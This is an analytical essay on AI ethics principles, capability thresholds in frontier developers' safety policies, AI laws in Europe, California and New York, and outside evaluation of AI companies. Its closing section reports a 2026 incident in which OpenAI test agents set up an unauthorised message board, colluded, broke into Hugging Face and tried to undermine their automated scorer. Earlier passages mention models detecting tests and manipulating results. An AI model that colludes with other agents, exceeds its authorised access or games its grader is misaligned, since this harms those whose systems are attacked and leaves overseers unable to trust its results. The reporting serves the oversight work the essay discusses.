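The best-known experiment on whether a code of ethics changes people's decisions tested an older document, the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals that adopted its first code in 1972. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at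 random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

All the participants then considered 11 dilemmas, most based on questions that real developers had posted online. For each, they chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to the students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma. In one dilemma, modelled on a dispute over self-driving-car technology, they chose between staying late at work and copying company data to a personal drive to continue at home. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would copy the data, as did six of the 56 who had not.

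Nineteen students recognised a dilemma about software that cheats an emissions test as the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would have written the software. Other students were more willing to write it. This is weak evidence that a story about consequences works better than a list of duties, because knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and the students who knew about it may have been more careful to begin with.

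This experiment doesn't support the strong conclusions that writers on AI ethics have drawn from it. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) called the results disillusioning and concluded that the development of AI often has very little to do with the values in the guidelines. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a study of industry practice, cited the experiment for the claim that the ACM code had had no impact on how practitioners work. But the experiment measured only what people thought they would do in hypothetical situations. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the code's text adds to a general appeal. With only about 50 professionals in each group, it would usually have missed an effect of ten percentage points on an evenly divided answer.

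Effects of about that size do exist. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 honesty oaths in an online game in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States could earn money by evading tax. Most players first took one of the oaths, and a comparison group took none. Ten oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 made no clear difference, and experts could not predict which would work best. So words alone can change behaviour somewhat. But these oaths were personal promises about an act minutes away, whereas researchers who signed the Asilomar list promised nothing so definite.

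Adding enforcement to a code of conduct helps some people more than others. *Good apples in good barrels* reports a laboratory test in which participants saw a code of conduct and could earn extra money by acting unethically. Those who had observed strict enforcement behaved better, but only if they were already more conscientious people.

The newest evidence comes from configuration files that developers leave in their projects for AI coding agents to read before starting work. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) used two language models to search 40,079 of these files for statements matching any of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles, and checked samples by hand. They found matches in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the 8,893 projects. The accountability statements mostly required a human to approve an action. The transparency statements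 told the agent to explain its work and report it honestly, and the fairness statements covered accessibility and translation.

These instructions are much more specific than any published principle, probably because whoever wrote them had a particular task in mind. They are also narrower, mostly protecting the project's developers and maintainers, less often the software's users, and rarely society or the environment. Gao and colleagues caution that many of the instructions may simply be good engineering practice, and that whether agents follow them remains untested.

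### The objections

The most common complaint about these lists is that their principles are vague. People can easily sign a vague principle because it is difficult to break. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) question what several of the Asilomar principles mean. One principle is that there should be "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers, which could describe almost any meeting between them. Another would give people control over the data they generate, but it doesn't cover data that others collect about them.

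Principles can also conflict, and the Asilomar list does not rank them. To check whether its hiring software treats ethnic groups equally, a company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which the applicants may prefer to keep private. The conflict is sharper for frontier AI, where developers should foster a culture of transparency under one Asilomar principle, but show restraint in racing and strictly control self-improving systems under others. Anthropic had METR redact evidence about how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. That evidence would have informed the public but might also have helped rivals go faster, so someone could cite the list for or against the redaction.

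Few lists have any means of enforcement. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, had collected more than 160 AI guidelines by 2020 and found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten. Critics suspect that unenforced lists appeal to companies because publishing one looks responsible and may put off regulators. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* repeats the description of such guidelines as a "'trust us' form" of corporate self-governance. Companies can also drop their commitments. After staff protests in 2018, Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to build weapons, and in February 2025 it deleted the pledge.

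The Asilomar conference was by invitation only. Blue and Hogan argue that it served to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is a central moral priority, and that it kept the public out and strengthened the industry's control over the rules. They are right about the public's exclusion, and who writes a list does affect its content. The Montréal process, which involved citizens, included solidarity and sustainability, which were among the rarest values in the 84 documents. The claim about industry control fits less well with what followed. In 2023 and 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for halts that governments would impose if necessary, and the heads of the leading companies refused to sign.

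Defenders of principles reply that the objectors expect the wrong thing from them. They say a list gives people a shared vocabulary that the writers of binding rules later adopt. For example, the EU's AI Act has requirements that go back to the 2019 ethics guidelines from the EU's expert group, and the 2023 pause letter quoted an Asilomar principle to argue that developers were not planning with the care they had endorsed. But both examples come from AI, where many lists were in circulation and lawmakers had many other reasons to act. Neurotechnology had only a few lists, so it allows a cleaner test.

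### Neurotechnology as a test

Neurotechnology means devices that record or alter the activity of the brain and nerves, from implants for paralysed patients to headbands sold for meditation. In November 2017 the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, the philosopher Sara Goering and 23 colleagues published four ethical priorities for it in *Nature*. The priorities concerned privacy and consent, agency and identity, the enhancement of healthy people, and bias. Among other things, the group proposed that people's brain data should stay private unless they actively chose to share it, and that governments should strictly regulate its sale.

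Within four years, in 2021, Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment and later bought one of the company's headsets. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. The California statute gives consumers rights they can use against a company, while the same legislature's resolution on the Asilomar principles did not.

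UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for protection of mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-therapeutic use on children, and warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity. Like all UNESCO recommendations, it is not legally binding. States are supposed to report on how they implement it, but they face no penalty if they don't act. After a year, it is too early to look for effects.

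The defenders' reply is therefore partly right. Wording from a scientists' proposal reached a constitution, two statutes and a global recommendation in eight years. But almost all of what became binding concerns privacy, where legislators could add a new type of data to existing laws. The priorities on identity and enhancement have had much less effect because there was no existing statute to add them to. Publishing the list was also not enough. Yuste worked with Chilean legislators on the amendment, and the foundation he helped set up campaigned for the American laws. It also helped that few companies had much to lose in 2021, which is not true of frontier AI.

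### Three Asilomar principles in 2026

**Race avoidance.** Under Principle 5, teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Hassabis and Musk both signed it, and in 2026 they run competing AI companies. There was little cooperation for most of the intervening years. Both men, among others, have endorsed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, which counts as some cooperation, as does the White House accord. But the companies have not agreed on common limits to the rate of progress, and those that paused did so alone. In terms of the five stages, the principle is agreed, and companies have begun to adopt parts of it.

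**Safety.** Principle 6 calls for AI systems to remain safe and secure during their whole "operational lifetime", and for people to be able to verify this "where applicable and feasible". Developers did not meet this standard in 2026, as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models showed. But under this wording, a company could argue that the models were still in testing, so their operational lifetime had not begun, or that nobody yet knows how to verify the safety of a frontier model, so verification was not feasible. The principle is even harder to satisfy with open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards after release.

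**Recursive self-improvement.** Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth. In 2017 this looked like a distant concern, and the organisers listed it under longer-term issues. Now AI does part of the research behind new models, and METR thinks this probably explains most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Read literally, the principle may still not apply, because the companies build general-purpose models that happen to be good at AI research, and they could deny having designed them for self-improvement.

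If the principle does apply, the measures so far are mild. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven research, and the company is experimenting with the 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November. The principle doesn't define "strict", so Anthropic can decide for itself whether 14 days is enough.

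## Capability thresholds in company policies and law

Developers could sign up to "strict safety and control measures" in 2017 because nobody had to specify what the measures would be or when they would start. A capability threshold is an attempt to settle both in advance. The developer names an ability that would make an AI model dangerous and promises particular safeguards for any model that has it. Researchers proposed such rules in 2023, and most of the leading companies adopted them. Europe and California have since turned parts of the idea into law. Over the same period, the companies weakened or qualified their promises to stop if the safeguards weren't ready.

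### How the rule works and where it fails

Under the rule, the developer names a dangerous capability, sets the level at which it becomes unacceptable without protection, tests each new model against that level, and then applies the stated safeguards or stops.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets a typical threshold for one dangerous capability, the production of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic runs classifiers for such models, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards, and protects the models'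 weights from theft.

A developer choosing which capability to track needs a theory of how it would lead to harm, often years ahead, and developers have changed their minds. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company made this ability only a checkpoint for further testing, because it no longer thought the early forms were dangerous enough to require those safeguards. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks.

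A good threshold lets two people who have studied the same model agree on whether the model has crossed it. The phrase "significantly help" does not do this very well. In explaining its latest rewrite, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

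Better tests would help, but they are hard to run. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, because making a weapon takes more than knowledge of biology. Anthropic supported a trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

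METR (2026) reported that many developers had declined to join its experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers because they didn't want to do any of the tasks without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed the people whom AI helps most, which would make the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Future models may increasingly be able to detect a test and manipulate the result, which is one reason Anthropic gives for not guaranteeing that it can keep meeting its own standard on sabotage by AI.

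Even a clear test result is not much use if the safeguards don't exist yet. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for model weights, the highest meant to stop the most capable states. RAND judged that level "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that promises to reach that level before training a certain kind of model has in effect promised not to train the model.

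Finally, the company that wrote the rule can rewrite it just as it starts to apply. In mid-May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Later that month it announced that the standard applied to its newest model. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft by an employee. The argument is sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have found it as persuasive if the original standard had been easy to meet.

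### From the 2023 proposals to the Seoul commitments

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team tested whether early versions of the model could copy themselves and acquire resources. The models couldn't, but the exercise raised the question of what a company should do when a model eventually could. ARC Evals proposed that each developer publish a "responsible scaling policy" stating what level of capability its protections could handle, and under what conditions it would stop deploying or training models until the protections improved.

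Anthropic, which ARC Evals had advised, published the first such policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the containment levels that biologists use for dangerous microbes. Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones mostly undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood later models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that under the original policy Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

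In October 2023, 24 experts, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, published "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress". They wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safe and ethical use, and governments to require a licence for developing "exceptionally capable future models". They also wanted companies to promise, until regulation was ready, specific safety measures that they would take if specific dangerous capabilities appeared.

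TIME reported that the proposals were not new and closely matched the most popular ones in a survey of experts that May. Russell thought the difference was that governments were now asking researchers what to do. The roboticist Pieter Abbeel, who had not signed the earlier open letters, joined the paper because its tone was more optimistic.

Critics objected that licensing would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio called this "completely false", since only companies building the most capable models would need a licence. Russell pointed out that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies do, and that tens of thousands of cafés still open every year. Bengio's answer works as long as the definition of an exceptionally capable model is updated as the best models improve. If a legislature fixed it at the 2023 level, much smaller developers would also need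 licences within a few years as computing became cheaper.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signers included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also agreed to set thresholds beyond which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them.

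METR counted 12 companies that had published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline. That left eight of the 20 signers without one. The commitments were voluntary, so neither host government could penalise those eight.

### What the companies promise now

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. This commitment applied regardless of what its competitors did. In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced it with two lists. One contains the safeguards that Anthropic plans to have whatever other companies do. The other contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

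Anthropic's main reason is competition. The overall risk depends on every developer, so if one company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that stopped would also lose its influence on policy and its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act. But its tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

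A promise to delay survives in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
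- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise is likely to apply soon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close competitors, so a clear lead would be hard to prove. Companies also publish too little about their safeguards for any of them to have strong evidence about all the others. If rivals are close behind and their precautions are doubtful, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

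The rewrite strengthened other parts of the policy. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers the dangers of its models, its safeguards and its reasons for continuing. Roughly once a year, a third party must review whether the company has followed its procedures. Employees can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic may not use non-disparagement agreements to keep them from raising safety concerns in public. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission, has been able to demand an outside review of any Risk Report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to the company's prospectus for its stock-market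 listing.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, welcomed its emphasis on public reporting but worried that without sharp thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as further evidence that, apart from letting evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic will slow down only together with the industry. He says the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI.

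The argument from competition is serious, and it is better for a company to openly withdraw a promise it knows it would break. But the argument applies at almost any time, and most strongly when competition is fiercest, which is also when a promise to stop would matter most. It would also rule out even short unilateral pauses, yet Anthropic delayed a training run on its own in November 2026. A company can evidently pause for a few weeks, though the old policy might have required a pause of years.

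OpenAI and Google DeepMind had qualified their promises earlier. OpenAI's first framework ruled out deploying any model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, and ruled out developing one whose risk remained "critical". The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to release a model with High capability if it judges that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

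Google DeepMind's framework has always been more tentative. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low) before external release. For the levels that concern AI research, the model also needs one before large-scale use inside the company. But Google DeepMind presents many of its security measures as recommendations for the whole field, and whether it adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

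The three companies also set different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research:

| Company and version | Threshold for AI research | Response | Exception for competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI replaces all its researchers, or progress doubles largely because of AI | Planned security, monitoring and testing, with published reports | Delays depend on rivals |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical level: AI fully automates research, or a new model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | May relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system |
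| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI substantially speeds up progress, or can replace any research team at Google working on AI | Safety case and stronger security | Adoption may depend on the rest of the field |

Only OpenAI's entry includes an outright halt, but the halt requires a fivefold speed-up lasting several months. A doubling that would take Anthropic over its threshold would leave OpenAI well below its Critical level.

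### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, which makes this the best case for seeing what such a threshold does. There are two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

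- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is the faster of two rates: the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest one it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
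- Progress seems likely to accelerate even further if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic illustrates this with "effective scale", computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If both normally grow threefold in a year, effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why this takes much more than doubling the researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity. In Anthropic's illustration, if computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to provide the remaining 27-fold gain. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, they must improve three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

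Better algorithms take computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally in a simple economic model, output rises with the square root of labour when computing power stays the same. Doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra guesses that the necessary speed-up is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. These rough figures imply that work inside the company changes enormously before the official measure reaches two.

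Anthropic had trouble measuring the effect from the start. Its February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a survey of its own employees to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from those models was very low, mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since.

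Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July. The July revision dealt with a case in which AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement. It also wrote in the July revision that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

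In the public version of its next Risk Report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with what METR disclosed about the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

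METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR's larger assessment of Anthropic, published the same day, covered the months since. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about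 80% of the current acceleration.

A threshold of exactly two falls in the middle of these estimates. The condition about AI's share is easy to satisfy because it only has to be plausible. The rate is harder to judge because it depends on which models the analyst includes. The baseline is also uncertain, because if AI was already speeding up research before METR's comparison period ended in October 2025, the true acceleration is larger than the measured one. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

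Anthropic made its own announcement in a prospectus for investors. It filed the prospectus on 26 October, amended it on 2 November to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and amended it again on 10 November to state that it had now met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall pace of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on its observations of current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions and found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the second amendment, Anthropic says it does not think that model meets the threshold, although it is uncertain.

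These statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects. This is reasonable because by the time benchmarks show that progress has doubled, the research behind the improvement is months old. In the November amendments, Anthropic also acknowledged that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

But outsiders can't check an expectation as easily as a measurement. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them along with other evidence. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would have let outsiders try to assess Anthropic's expectation, but they might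 not have reached a firm conclusion.

The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold:

- It will fund ambitious research on protecting its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- It will log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or by AI systems.
- It will examine its models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings.
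- It will get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes together.
- It will publish its progress in Risk Reports, which at least one independent expert party will review.

These were already among the company's goals in February, so reaching the threshold had little immediate effect. In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. 杨 (2026) also reports, in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that the company was considering changing its policy to preserve human control over the development of new models. Twenty days after the second amendment, Amodei announced two steps that the policy did not require, the delay to the next training run and the experiment with the 14-day wait.

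Outside review may not be required yet either. It becomes mandatory when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic met the threshold based on its expectations for future models, so it can still hold that no existing model has crossed it.

The same announcement would have had much larger consequences a year earlier. Under version 2.2, a very similar threshold called for security strong enough to keep hackers working for states from stealing the model's weights, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without the required safeguards. Version 3.4 recommends that level of security for the industry, while Anthropic itself commits to researching how to achieve it.

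The reporting schedule may also be too slow. In Anthropic's illustration, effective scale grows threefold in six months at the baseline rate and ninefold at double that rate. The policy allows the company to publish Risk Reports six months apart, so as much progress can now take place between two reports as once took a year.

### The idea in law

The first laws on frontier AI built on the voluntary frameworks, as GovAI notes. The laws use computing power to determine which developers have duties, because developers can calculate it before training starts. Companies are still mostly responsible for identifying dangerous capabilities and setting the capability thresholds.

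| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in annual revenue | Largely the same developers as in California |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
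| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Researchers had the most direct influence in Europe. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify how. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice that would give the details. Bengio chaired the group working on technical measures to reduce risk. About a thousand companies, academics and other interested parties commented on the drafts, and the experts finished the Code in July 2025.

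Signing the Code is voluntary, and it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Those who don't sign have to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, developers write a safety framework that covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They define levels of risk, say which are acceptable, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. They may go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic removed a similar promise from its own policy seven months later, but the Code makes no general exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. The weakness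 is that the developer makes the first judgement of what is acceptable, so much depends on how closely the AI Office questions that judgement. The office has had the power to fine developers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how closely it will do this.

Academics influenced California's law too. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. He then asked a group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. That September, Newsom signed SB 53, which contains all three.

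SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a single incident involving a frontier model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain how the developer sets and applies its capability thresholds. Developers must follow their published frameworks, which makes some voluntary promises enforceable, though only the state's attorney general can sue them for a violation. A developer may still weaken its promises at any time if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

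It may even encourage companies to promise less, because a developer that falls short of an ambitious framework risks a fine it could avoid with a modest one. Anthropic covers legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so its scaling policy can include goals beyond its legal commitments. The fines are also small. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, and a $1 million fine is less than a thousandth of one per cent of that. Bad publicity and investor attention are probably stronger deterrents.

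In an early dispute under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework then required safeguards against the model acting on harmful goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Vague thresholds were an embarrassment for companies when frameworks were voluntary, but they can be a defence now that the law requires companies to follow their frameworks.

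The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The agreed changes removed the prohibition and lowered the maximum fine to $3 million, but they kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and added an office to oversee developers.

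The federal government has tried to override state laws of this kind. In the summer of 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard that would replace many state laws.

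The president cannot repeal a state's statute by executive order, so only Congress or the courts can override one. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without putting similar duties into federal law, US law would no longer require American developers to follow their own frameworks. They would still have their voluntary commitments, including the White House accord of September 2026, and their duties under the AI Act for models they sell in Europe.

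## Outside checks on AI developers

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but nearly everyone who knows whether a developer has done so works for that developer. Until 2026, companies showed outsiders very little beyond their finished models. Several have since promised to show much more, after a serious accident and under pressure from researchers who described what a credible check would involve.

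### What an outside check needs

An outside evaluator needs access to whatever the company makes claims about. For example, someone who can only chat with the released model can't test a claim that the company's monitoring software catches misbehaving AI agents. The evaluator also has to be independent enough to report bad news, which is hard for anyone who relies on the company for income or future access.

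It also matters who chooses what an evaluator examines. Suppose a company has ten safety procedures, two of which don't work, and the evaluator has time to examine five. If the evaluator picks five at random, the chance of including at least one broken procedure is about 78%. If the company picks and knows which two are broken, it can leave both out, and the evaluator can honestly report that everything examined worked.

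Finally, the evaluator must be free to publish. A report that only management reads may lead to fixes, but it gives regulators and customers no new reason to trust the company. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends transparency as the default, so that readers can judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. Companies have good reasons to withhold some things, such as instructions for getting past a safeguard, and most disputes are about who decides what must stay secret.

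Outside testing used to mean that a company gave a few organisations access to a nearly finished model shortly before release. OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) are typical of the better practice at the time. The company had given early and final versions of its o3 model to the American and British government institutes and to private evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and reported their findings "where possible and relevant". Uninvited researchers were worse off. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes how companies could suspend the accounts of people who probed their released models, often with no formal way to appeal, or even sue them.

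Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, described the limits of testing models just before release in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst accidents could happen long before release, while a company is using a model internally. Many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested.

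### The break-in at Hugging Face

An accident in July 2026 changed the companies' position. OpenAI was giving tens of thousands of AI agents a very hard cybersecurity test, and each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 began communicating through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). They also developed a hierarchy. The agent that had set up the board was running out of computing budget, so it passed its work to a successor with more, which assigned jobs to the others.

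OpenAI investigated and also let in a small outside team. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Two were METR staff and the third came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR published the report on 26 August, stating that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it.

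The team's most useful finding was that most of the attacking agents were looking for information about the automated scorer so that they could find better ways to undermine it, according to the passage by Cotra that Platformer quotes. Early accounts had said the agents broke in to steal the test answers. The agents' efforts to learn about the scorer were wasted, because it never checked the transcripts of their work. The investigators searched the records and found only three to six examples of agents briefly considering whether to alert a human to hacking.

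If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have prevented this by restricting access to the answers. But an agent with the goal of deceiving its grader may try to do so in any test, including safety tests. A company investigating itself might have reached the same conclusion, but outsiders would have had less reason to believe it.

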